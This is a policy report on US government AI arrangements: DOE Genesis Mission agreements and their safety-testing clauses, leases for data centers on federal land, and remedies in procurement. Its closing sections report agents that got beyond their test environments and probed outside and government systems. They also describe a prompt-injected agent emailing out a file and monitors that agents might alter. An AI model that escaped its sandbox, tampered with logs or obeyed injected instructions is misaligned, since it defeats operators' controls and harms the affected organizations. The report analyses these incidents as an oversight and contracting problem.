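Anthropic belongs to the Genesis effort but remains excluded from Pentagon work, so a team that takes Pentagon money for a Genesis project should check whether it may use Claude.

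The companies' benefits are harder to value in dollars. A fusion physicist who uses a model every day can tell its developer where its reasoning fails, in a field where the developer probably employs few experts. A company can also advertise that a national laboratory uses its product. Scientists may come to depend on one company's agents, a risk Tillipman also raised about the dollar offers. None of this is improper, but although officials call the pledges donations, some of the companies will probably ask for payment later.

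### What a research team's agreement gives a company

DOE's terms for research teams are much more specific. The Department of Energy's *Sample Other Transaction Agreements for DE-FOA-0003612* (2026), posted on March 31, 2026, contains the templates for the $293 million competition. Like the Pentagon in its AI prototype deals, DOE chose other transaction agreements, so an award counts as neither a purchase nor a grant. The awardee signs a funding agreement with DOE, and the team members sign a project agreement among themselves. The parties negotiate the details, so signed agreements may differ from the templates.

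The vetting focuses on foreign influence. A foreign company can take part only with a waiver, and China, Russia, North Korea, Iran and Belarus may not own or control any team member. Lead researchers must disclose their other funding and their foreign connections. Everyone must do the work in the United States unless DOE agrees otherwise. If DOE finds a risk, it can require a person or company to leave the project, and the awardee can't appeal the findings of the security review.

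DOE dealt with model weights directly here, which Oak Ridge's terms for supercomputer users do not. The templates count weights as "AI artifacts", together with data, code and prompts. Each party owns the artifacts it develops alone, and the parties jointly own what they develop together. For a model that the team makes by training an existing one further, they can choose among three arrangements:

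| Option | Who owns the new weights | Likely effect if a developer contributes a closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Developing party owns | Whoever did the training | The developer keeps control, because use still depends on the license for its original model |
| Joint ownership | Both | The laboratory owns a share of weights it may be unable to run without a license |
| Split | The company owns the weights for the task, the laboratory owns the architecture and training code | Hard to apply, because the developer already owns the architecture |

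The government keeps a free license to copy, adapt and distribute copyrightable results, though for an agreed period it can't disclose data that the company has marked as protected. The data use template sets that period at five years.

Laboratory data is probably what a frontier developer would value most, and DOE has sensibly restricted its use. Each side may use the other's existing data, code and models only for the project and must stop when it ends, unless they agree on a new license. For example, a developer that receives 20 years of fusion measurements from a laboratory may not train its next commercial model on them. The developer may, however, use the project's own products for internal, non-commercial research. Any outside AI service the team uses must have controls that prevent the provider from keeping the team's data or training on it.

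The company can also gain commercially. The template agreement for working with a laboratory gives it an option to negotiate an exclusive license to the laboratory's inventions in an agreed field, for reasonable compensation. A chemical company could use such a license to keep competitors from using a new catalyst. The company and the laboratory don't pay each other under the template agreement.

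The Department of Energy says the awards include computing at the laboratories, but the data use template still requires teams to follow each facility's rules, "including computing allocations". A company on a winning team can therefore expect some computing time for its project, but it does not gain a general right to run other jobs.

### A safety test before release

DOE states in the funding agreement that these awards are meant to develop and deploy "self-improving AI models" and automated scientific work. The safety terms are in the data use template, which is part of the project agreement. The parties must carry out a safety assessment and red-team testing, in which testers deliberately try to get harmful results, before the team releases a model or dataset that "could enable harmful capabilities" or lets outsiders use it. DOE's examples of such capabilities are pathogen design, chemical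 weaponization and attacks on critical infrastructure.

This is a model-safety condition in the full sense, and INCITE and ALCC have nothing like it. Some of the template's other terms support it:

| Term | What the team must do |
|---|---|
| Risk plan | Identify, measure and reduce risks, following NIST's voluntary risk framework |
| Model card | List known risks and recommended safeguards for each released model |
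| Logs | Keep enough detail about training and testing to support safety audits |
| Controlled distribution | Add safeguards "commensurate with risk" if it releases a high-risk model |
| Security incidents | Report them promptly to the other party |

The condition could matter soon, because agencies want the Genesis Mission to make biology "as predictable as the physical sciences". Suppose a laboratory, a university and an AI company train a model to design enzymes that break down plastic. If the model might also redesign a toxin, the team has to test it before posting the weights. Say it produces a plausible toxin design in 3 of 50 attempts. The template sets no threshold for how many is too many, so the team itself decides whether to restrict access, keep the model private or release it with safeguards.

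The team also decides whether the model "could enable" harm in the first place, although its members may be eager to publish. The assessment must follow "the NIST standard applicable for the project", but DOE doesn't name the standard, so two teams with similar models could do very different amounts of testing.

A team might be able to leave out the testing condition, because DOE encourages but doesn't require teams to use its templates. For teams that choose proprietary data rights, DOE's list of the minimum contents of a project agreement includes warranties, the protection of shared data and the ownership of AI artifacts, but not safety testing. DOE sees the signed agreement as part of the first milestone, before it makes any milestone payment, though teams may redact sensitive business terms that aren't relevant to compliance. An official could use that review to check whether the testing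 clause is still in the agreement.

For frontier developers, the clause's main limitation is its scope. It refers to "models" in general, but it belongs to an agreement about one project. A developer that contributes its existing model would reasonably argue that the clause covers the model the team builds, not the developer's sales to everyone else. The developer's next flagship model, trained on its own computers with its own data, would be even further outside the clause's scope.

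DOE's rules on foreign access do little to fill these gaps. For two years after an award ends, the awardee needs permission to give unpublished data or weights to a foreign-controlled company, but DOE exempted open-source releases. A team could therefore need approval to send its weights to one British company but not, under this rule, to publish them worldwide. The exemption makes sense for open science, since DOE wants other researchers to use the results, but it leaves the safety test and export-control law as the main safeguards for open models.

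### Access to a model and access to a machine

Researchers at Oak Ridge have connected Google's AlphaEvolve to the Frontier supercomputer through an early-access program. AlphaEvolve writes many variations of existing code, and the researchers test which ones run faster or use less energy. Oscar Hernandez, a computer scientist at the laboratory, told MeriTalk that some work that could have taken months or years now takes days. His team had to define the goal carefully and reward correct results as well as fast ones.

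In this project, the laboratory uses a company's model. This differs from a company using the laboratory's supercomputer, although both could be described as "Google on Frontier".

| Arrangement | Who decides what runs | Main safety concern |
|---|---|---|
| A scientist sends questions to a company's model | The scientist | Whether the model gives wrong or dangerous help |
| A company's model proposes code for a laboratory machine | Laboratory staff | Whether anyone checks the code before it runs |
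| A company trains its own model on a laboratory machine | The company, within the terms of its award | What the finished model can do, and who can steal it |

Only the last arrangement gives a developer more computing for training. The tokens and model access included in the $2.5 billion in pledges fall under the first two. An official who wants to attach conditions should therefore first ask what is being provided and to whom. For example, rules on human review suit a model that writes code for Frontier, while testing before release suits a model that a company trained on it.

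Human review may not keep up with AI systems' output, however. Experts must test AlphaEvolve's code thoroughly before they put it into scientific software, and Hernandez said people are "starting to become the bottleneck" in verification. Experts also have to judge whether the experiments that AI systems propose are safe. If a system proposes 1,000 changes a week and the staff can check 100, the laboratory has to slow the system down or accept unreviewed work, and a condition that only requires a person "in the loop" doesn't specify which.

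### Jointly financed machines

A company that helps pay for a government supercomputer may get some of its computing power in return, as AMD does with Lux. This puts the company in a stronger position than one that donates tokens.

Even a small share of such a machine provides a lot of computation. Oak Ridge reserves half of Lux for the Genesis Mission. If AMD took one-fifth of the other half, it would have 350,000 node-hours a year. On the assumptions in the previous section, that would yield about 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly nine times as many as a million node-hours on Frontier, though at lower numerical precision. Unlike an INCITE team, AMD presumably needs only the facility's approval to use that time.

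DOE has also partnered with AMD on Discovery, another Oak Ridge machine, and with Nvidia and Oracle on Solstice and Equinox at Argonne. Who owns each machine matters because an owner can usually set rules for everyone who uses it. How the partners divide computing time matters as much as how they divide the cost. A company that pays 40 percent of the cost and gets 40 percent of the hours has bought computing at cost, on a site with power, cooling and expert staff. If DOE chose the company without competition, nobody can tell whether a rival would have accepted 20 percent of the hours.

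The agreement should also specify what the company may run on its share. If the company can rent its hours to a frontier developer, the developer could carry out a large training run at a national laboratory without a research proposal, a publication requirement or a safety review. DOE could prevent this by applying the testing clause from its research-team template to every model trained on the machine.

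### The dispute over money

Trump's order made the Genesis Mission's work subject to congressional funding. The White House requested $1.2 billion for DOE's AI and quantum office in fiscal 2027, but both chambers rejected the request. In November the Senate Appropriations Committee proposed up to about $467.8 million for Genesis work across three DOE offices. The two sums cover different sets of offices, so the difference between them isn't a precise measure of the cut. According to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, DOE was still operating at 2026 funding levels under a stopgap law that lasts until December 11.

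Gil says the mission is "limited by funding" and that partnerships are important for this reason. This is a fair argument for accepting companies' help, but limited funding also weakens DOE's position when it sets terms. If the department can't replace donated computing, it will find it harder to turn down a donor who refuses a safety condition.

Critics worry that Genesis is growing at the expense of other science. Asad Ramzanali, a White House science official under President Biden, told Liu that the $293 million competition was a good idea, but he was concerned that Trump had also proposed cutting the National Science Foundation by 55 percent, from about $8.8 billion to $4.0 billion. He wanted the government to fund both, because future advances in AI may come from biologists and mathematicians as well as AI researchers. The foundation replied that its work complements DOE's.

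A more specific complaint is that Gil's own office is diverting research funds to Genesis. Gil rejected those reports in an interview with Zhang (2026), *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*. The budget figures above can't settle whether this happened, because they show what the White House requested and Congress offered, not how DOE moved money among existing programs.

One scientist's experience shows how priorities have changed. Farren Isaacs, a synthetic biologist at Yale, learned in January 2026 that the federal program behind a grant he was trying to renew was ending. Riddle (2026) reported in *Trump administration launches $5B AI initiative aimed at advancing science* that he then won a Genesis award. Isaacs called himself fortunate because his laboratory was already developing AI to design synthetic genomes. A biologist whose work didn't involve AI would have had much less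 chance of replacing a lost grant this way.

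## Building private data centers on federal land

A developer can also lease federal land and put its own computers there. The government provides the site, while the company owns the building and the chips, chooses what runs on them, and does not have to submit a research proposal or publish a paper. At Oak Ridge, by contrast, AMD shares a machine with the laboratory's scientists. In January 2025, President Biden attached model-safety conditions to this kind of support for private data centers. President Trump revoked the conditions six months later, before anyone could have built a data center under them.

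### What a federal site offers

A large AI data center needs land, permits and as much electricity as a city. The Department of Energy (DOE) listed 16 possible sites in its *AI Infrastructure on DOE Lands Request for Information* and advertised existing energy infrastructure and fast permitting.

A government-owned plant in Paducah, in western Kentucky, enriched uranium until 2013, and the site still has the transmission lines, water supply, fiber and roads that the work required. The companies planning a data center there expect this infrastructure to speed up construction, according to Rigzone's *DOE, Private Partners Launch $100B Data Center Project in Kentucky*.

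Other sites offer less. At Idaho National Laboratory, DOE offered tens of thousands of acres but no access to its own power network or fiber, according to Hogan Lovells' *DOE opens the door to AI data centers and energy projects*. It also offered no water rights, which developers would have to buy on the open market.

Permitting is not always easier on federal land, because a federal lease can require an environmental review that a project on private land might avoid. DOE planned to shorten these reviews by liberally using categorical exclusions, which exempt types of projects that normally have little environmental effect. The history of the land can also complicate a project. One of the two Oak Ridge tracts includes the site of a demolished uranium plant that is now part of a national historical park. In its *Request for Proposal No. DE-ORR-0037830* (2025), DOE presumed that a data center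 there would have to convey the scale of the old building, which was a mile from end to end.

Still, a site like Paducah could support far more training than an award of supercomputer time. The companies plan more than 1.2 gigawatts of computing there, enough to run 800,000 chips if each draws 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the other equipment. If each chip performs at most 2 × 10¹⁵ half-precision operations per second and achieves 35 percent of that in training, the campus could match the estimated computation used to train Grok 4 in about ten days. Doing the same computation with ALCC's entire yearly pool of time on Frontier would take 13 years.

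### Biden's conditions

Biden signed Executive Order 14141 on January 14, 2025, six days before he left office. He told the Pentagon and DOE each to find at least three sites for private data centers, if possible, and to choose developers by June 30. Section 4(h) of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), lists the conditions.

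Three of the lease terms concerned the models:

- Whoever owned or operated a frontier data center on the site had to sign a memorandum with the AI Safety Institute, as Commerce's testing center was then called. It would provide for research and evaluations on models that anyone developed, modified, ran or stored there, to assess "national-security or other significant risks".
- Owners and operators had to work with the government on regularly recurring assessments of the national-security implications of models developed on federal sites.
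- Everyone had to follow federal standards for cyber, supply-chain and physical security, which expressly covered model weights.

The testing memorandum is clearly a model-safety condition. The recurring assessments also qualify, although Biden put them in a term about using AI for defense, so officials might have spent as much time on a model's military usefulness as on its dangers. Weight security is a borderline case because it is a security rule, but one that protects the model itself rather than the government's files.

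All three terms had limits. Biden set no standard for models to meet and gave the evaluators no power to delay a release. The two Secretaries had to include the terms only as far as their legal authority and the public interest allowed, which left them considerable discretion. A developer could also avoid the terms by training its most dangerous model on private land.

The testing term would also be weak if, for example, an investment firm built and operated the data center and rented it to a frontier developer. The firm would sign the memorandum but would have no right to give the developer's model to the evaluators. Its own agreement with the developer would have to require the developer to provide the model for testing.

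Biden also wanted the public to benefit more broadly. Developers would pay fair market value for the land and cover other costs, including environmental reviews and eventual decommissioning. They would offer spare computing capacity to startups and commit to providing their models for national-security work at market rates or better. The national-security commitment could have been difficult for Anthropic, which would have needed to know whether it could still impose its two limits on military use.

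### Trump's replacement

Trump signed Executive Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), on July 23, 2025. The order revokes Biden's order, and Section 9 directs DOE and the Interior Department to offer sites after consulting industry.

| Subject | Order 14141 (Biden) | Order 14318 (Trump) |
|---|---|---|
| Testing of models | Memorandum with the AI Safety Institute | No condition |
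| National-security assessments | Regularly recurring | No condition |
| Security of model weights | Federal standards | No condition |
| Investors | Report funding, and limit anyone officials consider a security risk | No condition |
| Government use of models | At market rates or better | No condition |
| Electricity | New clean power, matched to use hour by hour | No clean-power condition; gas and coal equipment qualifies for support |
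| Costs | Developer pays, including fair market value for land | No lease price; Commerce to arrange financial support for qualifying projects |
| Spare computing | Plan to offer it to startups and small firms | No condition |
| Chips | Buy a share made in the United States, or plan to qualify them | No condition |
| Schedule | Aim to start building by January 2026 and reach full capacity by the end of 2027 | No deadline for construction |

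Trump did not forbid any of Biden's conditions, so DOE can still negotiate them. But a DOE official who wants a testing clause now has to propose it and persuade a bidder to accept it, when the bidder knows the President hasn't asked for one.

Trump's order also covers military land. It directs the Secretary of Defense to lease suitable land competitively when he considers it necessary or desirable to support the department's energy, workforce and mission needs. The leases are "subject to security and force protection considerations". Force protection means keeping troops and bases safe, so it would justify background checks on construction workers more easily than tests of what an AI model can do. Biden had ordered the Pentagon to write regulations within a year to protect the computing hardware on its sites, with penalties for violations, but Trump revoked Biden's order before the regulations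 were due.

### The sites and the developers

DOE narrowed its list of 16 sites to four and asked companies for proposals in the fall of 2025. The dates in the table come from the law firm Perkins Coie, except those for Idaho, which come from Hogan Lovells, another law firm.

| Site | Call for proposals | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho National Laboratory | September 8, 2025 | DOE expected to choose several projects by mid-December 2025 but does not appear to have announced any |
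| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | September 30, 2025 | DOE turned down the proposals for now |
| Savannah River, South Carolina | September 30, 2025 | DOE chose Amentum in July 2026 to negotiate a lease |
| Paducah, Kentucky | October 31, 2025 | DOE chose Brookfield and NextEra Energy in July 2026 |

The Paducah plan is the most detailed. Brookfield, an investment firm, would develop and operate a 1.8-gigawatt campus. NextEra would build two gigawatts of gas-fired generation and up to 2.6 gigawatts of batteries, according to the Department of Energy (DOE)'s *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026). The companies would pay the full cost, which DOE estimates at more than $100 billion. A Brookfield spokesperson estimated in WTOP News' *Federal government to turn a Kentucky uranium plant into an AI data* (2026) that about 70 percent of that would go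 to servers, chips and other equipment. DOE expects construction to finish in 2031, while the companies expect 2032. Kentucky's utility regulator still had to approve the power agreement when DOE announced the project.

Brookfield was still talking to possible customers at that point, so no frontier developer had publicly agreed to use the campus. The landlord problem in Biden's testing term could easily arise at Paducah as a result.

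Amentum, an engineering contractor, proposes a one-gigawatt data center at Savannah River with about two gigawatts of its own generation, starting with gas and moving to nuclear power. The DOE agency that runs the site stressed that it had selected Amentum for negotiations and had not awarded a lease, according to MeriTalk's *NNSA Selects Amentum for AI Data Center Project*.

The largest project is outside the four sites, at Portsmouth, Ohio, another former uranium plant. DOE is working there with a consortium led by the Japanese company SoftBank on a ten-gigawatt data center. According to Rigzone, Japan is providing $33.3 billion for 9.2 gigawatts of gas generation there, under an investment agreement with the United States. Biden's terms would have required the developers to report who was financing the project. Under his order, gas plants counted as clean power only if they captured at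 least 90 percent of their carbon dioxide.

DOE had not finished the leases at Portsmouth or Paducah by late August 2026. A DOE spokesman said the department would focus on completing and signing them instead of pursuing Oak Ridge, as Pounds reported in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*. The spokesman did not rule out data centers at Oak Ridge later.

### The terms a landlord asks for

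DOE's request for Oak Ridge proposals gives the clearest public view of what it wants in a lease, even though it accepted none of the offers. The general terms are mostly those of a careful landlord:

| Subject | DOE's term |
|---|---|
| Condition of the land | As it is, with the developer paying to prepare it |
| Utilities | The developer arranges and pays for them, unless DOE agrees otherwise |
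| Entry | DOE staff may enter at reasonable times, or at any time in an emergency |
| Subleases and transfers | Only with DOE's written approval |
| Ending the lease early | Possible under conditions that the lease will define |
| When the lease ends | The developer removes what it built and restores the land, unless DOE keeps the buildings |

Under the restoration term, the developer must survey the site's plants, wildlife, soil and water before building, and DOE may monitor the restored land for more than five years after the lease ends.

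DOE's right of entry would do little for model safety, because inspecting a data center doesn't show what information about pathogens a model can provide. Its control over subleases could be much more useful. DOE may refuse one for "any justifiable reason". If the Paducah lease has the same term, and Brookfield's deal with an AI company counts as a sublease, DOE could require the AI company to sign a testing agreement for its model before approving the deal.

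A developer could also offer to pay part of its rent in computing time for Commerce's testing center, which has too little. In Idaho, DOE wanted mainly cash rent but let applicants propose non-cash contributions, according to Holland & Knight (2025).

### Public return or faster construction

The case for Biden's approach is that a good federal site is valuable and may be hard for a company's rivals to find, so the government can reasonably ask for more than rent in return. The government also has its own interest in security, because the theft of a developer's model weights could harm many people with no stake in the company. The developer has good reason to protect its weights, but it will compare the cost of doing so with its own losses.

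The case for Trump's approach is that developers may be able to build on private land without such conditions. Strict terms could then leave federal sites empty, and the government would get neither the data centers nor the safeguards. Each extra term also takes time to negotiate. Biden's electricity term could have been especially slow to meet, because data centers run day and night and developers would have needed enough new clean power for every hour.

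That argument is much stronger against the electricity term than against the testing term, and Trump could have dropped the electricity term while keeping the other. Supplying a gigawatt campus with clean power every hour would require billions of dollars of construction. A testing memorandum requires some staff time and access to a model, and five companies have signed testing agreements with the Commerce Department's center without getting any land in return.

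A lease condition would add something even if the leading developers already take part voluntarily, because a company can leave a voluntary program when its relations with the government worsen. It would be harder for the company to break a lease on a campus that holds $70 billion of its equipment.

Companies submitted proposals for the Oak Ridge site and DOE turned them down, so lack of interest doesn't explain why it is empty. But the companies bid after Trump had revoked Biden's conditions, so their interest doesn't show whether they would have accepted a testing clause.

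### Why the two orders can't be compared by results

Nobody built a data center under Biden's order, which lasted 190 days. Had officials kept to its timetable, they would have chosen developers only three weeks before Trump revoked the order. DOE missed the March 31, 2025, deadline for soliciting proposals. It was still asking for information in April and issued its first solicitation in September. The order's conditions may have played no part in the delay, since the officials carrying it out worked for a new president with different priorities.

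Comparing construction dates also doesn't show whether Biden's conditions would have produced a data center sooner. He wanted sites at full capacity by the end of 2027, and DOE expects Paducah to be complete in 2031, but his date was a target that no developer had accepted. He also allowed only three months to solicit proposals and choose winners, while DOE took almost nine months at Paducah under the lighter rules.

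If DOE reopens Oak Ridge, it could get better evidence by asking each bidder for two offers on the same tract, one with a testing agreement and one without. The differences in rent and completion date would show roughly how much rent and time DOE would lose by requiring the agreement.

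## Checking compliance and responding to failures

After a company signs an agreement, officials need to know whether it is complying and what they can do if it isn't. For purchases, they have many remedies, from temporarily switching off a model to excluding the company from federal contracts. DOE can also cut off a company's supercomputer time. Most of these powers are much older than language models, and they are better suited to protecting the government as a customer than to making a developer fix a dangerous model.

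### After the contract is signed

The contracting officer must collect the notices the contract requires and pass them to people who understand them. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, a supplier shows that it complies with GSA's clause mainly through paperwork: the terms it passed on to subcontractors, their written assurances and a record of its own checks. A complete file is therefore weak evidence of how the model currently behaves.

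The agency should repeat its original tests at regular intervals as well as after each notice. According to Pullin and colleagues, GSA's June draft let officials test without warning and required them to disclose their benchmarks only if they cited them to justify action against the contractor. Whatever the contract says about disclosure, an official who may act on a result should keep the questions, answers, scores and exact model version, because the contractor will ask for them.

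GSA's clause requires suppliers to preserve records of a security incident for 90 days. GSA's procedure for excluding a contractor can take longer than that when the company disputes the facts, so an official who expects a dispute should ask in writing for the records to be kept longer.

### Remedies under a contract

| Remedy | Legal basis | Who decides | How quickly it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend use of the model | GSA's clause, where the contract includes it | The agency, through its contracting officer | At once |
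| Demand correction | The contract's own terms | The contracting officer | By the date in the letter |
| Decline to renew | The contract's option terms | The contracting officer | When the current period ends |
| Terminate for convenience | Standard commercial terms (FAR 52.212-4) | The contracting officer | On notice |
| Terminate for cause | The same terms, with GSA's cap on decommissioning costs | The contracting officer | Usually after a chance to fix the problem |
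| Suspend the company | FAR subpart 9.4 and GSA's supplement | GSA's Suspension and Debarment Official | On notice, before the company replies |
| Debar the company | The same rules | The same official | About four months if the company disputes the facts |
| Sue for false claims | False Claims Act | A court | Often years |

"Suspension" can mean stopping staff from using a model or keeping a company from winning new federal contracts while officials investigate. A headline about the government suspending a developer could mean either.

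Suspending use is usually the best first response because an agency can do it in minutes and reverse it just as easily. GSA's clause doesn't require the agency to prove a violation first. But the agency's own staff lose the tool, so an agency with only one model will hesitate longer than one with three.

An agency that pays by the token with no minimum spend can simply stop using the model and owe nothing more, without finding anyone at fault. Many civilian agencies would probably do this with an unsatisfactory chatbot, and the public might never learn why.

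The government can formally terminate a contract for convenience, because it no longer wants the contract, or for cause, because the company broke the terms. If it terminates for convenience, it pays for the work done plus reasonable charges. If it terminates for cause, it must show that the company broke the terms, and if it turns out to have lacked good cause, the law treats the termination as one for convenience. A cautious contracting officer who strongly suspects a breach but has weak test records may therefore choose convenience from the start, even though the agency then can't charge the supplier for decommissioning under GSA's clause.

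GSA also has some influence over suppliers who refuse new terms. Mondaq's *The GSA AI Clause Clock Is About To Start* (2026) warns that GSA can decline to renew a Schedule contract if the supplier hasn't accepted a pending modification. But a supplier's renewal date could be years away. Suppliers were to have 60 days to accept the modification. GSA scheduled the revision containing the AI clause for November 6, 2026, so the same 60 days would give them until about January 5, 2027.

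### Excluding a company

GSA revised its exclusion procedure in the same set of deviations as the AI clause; the text is in the memorandum by Koses. GSA staff refer serious contract improprieties or poor performance to the Suspension and Debarment Official, but send possible fraud or crime to GSA's inspector general instead.

The referral must include the evidence, a list of witnesses and an explanation of how debarment would affect GSA's programs. That explanation could decide the outcome for a frontier developer, because if hundreds of thousands of federal employees use its model every day, debarring the developer would hurt the government too.

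The official can start a debarment, decline, ask for more information or send the case to the inspector general. A company that receives a notice of proposed debarment has 30 calendar days to respond and can see the record behind it. It can also ask to argue its case in person, which normally happens within 20 days of the request. If material facts remain in dispute, GSA holds a hearing, normally within 45 days of choosing who will run it, and that person has 20 days to write up the findings. These periods add up to 115 days, not counting the time officials take to make decisions between steps.

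The hearing is fairly informal. Witnesses can testify by video and face cross-examination, but the rules of evidence used in federal court don't apply, so the official may consider hearsay. The company still gets much more procedural protection than Anthropic did before the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk.

A GSA contracting officer who finds a bidder not responsible, meaning unfit to receive a contract, must explain why in writing and, in most cases, send a copy to the Suspension and Debarment Official. Contracting officers are supposed to avoid repeating such findings on the same evidence, because a company that keeps losing contracts for the same reason is in effect debarred without a hearing.

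### When a broken promise becomes a false claim

The False Claims Act punishes companies that knowingly seek federal money they aren't entitled to. The government can recover three times its loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. "Knowingly" covers deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth, so a company can't escape liability by avoiding finding out whether its claims are true.

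A company can be liable under the False Claims Act even if it bills the government the correct price. Under the theory of implied certification, which the Supreme Court recognized in *Escobar* in 2016, a company that asks for payment can be liable if it misrepresents its compliance with a material requirement. A requirement is material, roughly, if the government would care enough about a violation to refuse payment. National Law Review's *The Expanding False Claims Act* reports that the Justice Department has increasingly used the law against companies over what they certify about cybersecurity, domestic sourcing and diversity programs, as well as over what they bill.

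According to Mondaq, OMB had this law in mind when its December 2025 memorandum on neutral language models declared compliance "material to contract eligibility and payment". Because that wording applies only to neutrality, the government would start from a stronger position in a case about a slanted chatbot than in one about a chatbot that explains how to make nerve gas.

In *Escobar*, however, the Court treated such labels as relevant but not decisive, and said that the government's continuing to pay in full when it knows about a violation is strong evidence that the violation isn't material. Suppose a supplier meets GSA's duty to report weakened guardrails by disclosing on time that its model now refuses fewer dangerous requests. If the agency files the notice and pays the next six invoices, it has damaged any later argument that the guardrails mattered to payment. Officials who think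 a change is serious should say so in writing before they pay again.

GSA's final wording also makes a neutrality case harder to win, because a company that promised only "reasonable efforts" toward accuracy, and made them, has kept its promise even if the model sometimes answers badly.

A supplier can face compliance risk from a model it doesn't control. Mondaq gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs and gets its model through a click-through agreement it can't negotiate. Under GSA's March draft, that company would have been responsible for its provider's compliance with no practical way to check it. The final clause requires less checking, so the company's risk now comes mostly from failing to disclose what it learns.

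In this hypothetical case, the agency has made notification of weakened guardrails material to payment. The developer emails the vendor that the guardrails have been weakened, but nobody tells the agency, and the vendor sends six monthly invoices of $100,000 each. The figures below assume a penalty of $20,000 per claim.

| The government's loss, if a court accepts it | Tripled | Penalties | Total |
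|---|---|---|---|
| All $600,000, because the tool was worthless | $1,800,000 | $120,000 | $1,920,000 |
| 10% of the price, or $60,000 | $180,000 | $120,000 | $300,000 |

Penalties matter most when invoices are small. If the vendor billed each of 40 agencies $1,000 a month for six months, it would collect $240,000 but face $4.8 million in penalties on 240 invoices.

Private citizens can bring these cases on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered. They filed 1,297 new cases in fiscal 2025, according to Mondaq. An engineer who knows that her employer hid a change could file one, and that possibility may worry a supplier more than any test an agency is likely to run. The law's recent record doesn't show how a court would treat such a case. The government recovered $6.8 billion under the law that year, but the largest procurement settlement, for $428 million, concerned false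 pricing data and double billing on weapons maintenance.

### Cutting off supercomputer time

At DOE's facilities, control over the machine replaces most of this legal machinery. The user agreement, the program's rules and, for Genesis research teams, the funding agreement give officials these powers:

| Power | Who uses it | How quickly it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Revoke accounts | The facility | At once |
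| Block new jobs | The facility | When a report is a month late |
| Take back unused hours | The program | On fixed dates during the year |
| Refuse renewal | The program's managers | At the end of the project year |
| Withhold a milestone payment | DOE | When the team claims the milestone |

A facility could also lock a company out of files left on the machine, including model weights, but this would work only if the company hadn't already copied them. Once it has, closing the account prevents the next training run but doesn't stop the company from using the finished model. The facilities' published terms also give them no clear right to withhold weights because a model is dangerous. An official who wants that power should write it into the award and require the weights to stay on the machine until someone has tested them.

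A facility can presumably close an account without announcing it, so outsiders couldn't easily tell whether DOE has used any of these powers against an AI project. In procurement, the best-documented cutoff remains the unlawful removal of Anthropic's models from civilian agencies in February 2026.

### Grok

In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok produced offensive outputs. The Pentagon announced its prototype agreement with xAI the same month, and more federal deals followed.

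The episode didn't keep xAI out of federal business. The later deals don't show whether an agency tested Grok privately first or asked xAI to change anything.

Officials would be better equipped for a similar episode today. If an update had loosened the model's behavioral constraints, GSA's clause would require notice within seven days, and an agency could suspend the model before receiving that notice. Offensive political content could also breach the neutrality terms. But an agency's version may behave differently from a public chatbot, so officials should try the same prompts on their own version before deciding how to respond.

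### Agents that reached outside systems

In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed incidents in which models got beyond their test environments. Some of the models reached other organizations' systems, and the Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI's agents had probed US government sites.

Technology companies seem to have worried about their federal business. On August 5, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) described them pitching ideas "to keep federal contracts flowing" while the White House worked with them on secret safety measures. Lawmakers attacked the administration's strategy as ad hoc.

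The companies' public relationship with the government then grew closer. By the end of October, the Pentagon had added ChatGPT to its portal, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had new government-wide discount deals. An agency may have privately suspended an order or added a condition, perhaps as one of the secret measures. Even if one did, both companies still signed new business with the government within weeks. OpenAI did pause training of its latest models, but it announced that step itself.

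In February, Anthropic lost access to agencies within hours for refusing a contract term, but incidents that bear directly on whether a developer can control its models had no comparable public effect on anyone's contracts. This is partly because purchasing rules don't easily cover such failures. GSA's clause was not yet in force that summer, and it would not have covered incidents during training anyway.

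An official could have tried debarment, because the Federal Acquisition Regulation allows it for any cause serious enough to affect a contractor's present responsibility. A developer that repeatedly lost control of its agents might qualify. The developer could respond that it had disclosed the incidents and tightened its controls, and officials normally give weight to such steps when they judge whether a company can be trusted now.

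### The ten incident practices

The federal agencies that published ten voluntary incident practices in October 2026 also published definitions that contracts could use. According to the National Law Review, they define a control incident as one in which AI agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's rules, controls or security measures, including those that set the limits of the task or keep people in charge. A near-miss is an event that didn't become an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

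Unlike an ordinary cybersecurity incident, which targets a computer system, a control incident starts with the AI system itself and does not require hacking. An agent could cause one by sending an unauthorized payment or contacting an outsider without permission.

"Uninstructed" excludes actions that an adversary directed. If a malicious web page tricks an agent into emailing out a file, the agencies treat the agent as instructed, so the trick alone doesn't make the email a control incident. GSA's 72-hour reporting duty would cover the email only if it might affect government data. A contract that copied the new definition without adding hijacked agents would leave some hijackings covered by neither the definition nor GSA's reporting duty.

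The practices are mainly for organizations that train or test agents on long tasks with little supervision. The right-hand column gives a possible contract requirement for each practice.

| Stage | Practice | A possible contract term |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls | Give each agent only the access it needs, and a way to stop it |
| Prepare | 2. Staff and organizational readiness | Complete a written risk assessment before a run starts |
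| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity | Monitor the model, its software and the network |
| Detect | 4. Testing and securing the monitors | Show that agents can't alter the logs |
| Respond | 5. Preserving and analyzing evidence | Keep weights, checkpoints and logs for a fixed period |
| Respond | 6. Shutting down the activity | Stop affected agents automatically and pause similar ones |
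| Recover | 7. Verifying containment before restarting | Replay the incident to show that the new controls would catch it |
| Report | 8. Coordinating with affected parties | Notify them by a deadline |
| Report | 9. Notifying the government | Report incidents and near-misses to Commerce's testing center |
| Report | 10. Sharing information publicly | Publish a summary, with an exception for security details |

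The practices on evidence, restart and government reporting would make the strongest contract terms, because an official can check whether the company followed them. The practice on risk assessments also tells companies to start only when leadership is satisfied with the risk, but that part would be nearly useless as a contract term because the company's leaders decide how much risk is acceptable.

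These duties would have to bind the developer, either through a direct agreement or through a promise the developer makes to the reseller. DOE is better placed when a company trains on a laboratory's supercomputer, because the facility could make the practices a condition of access and check the network logs itself.

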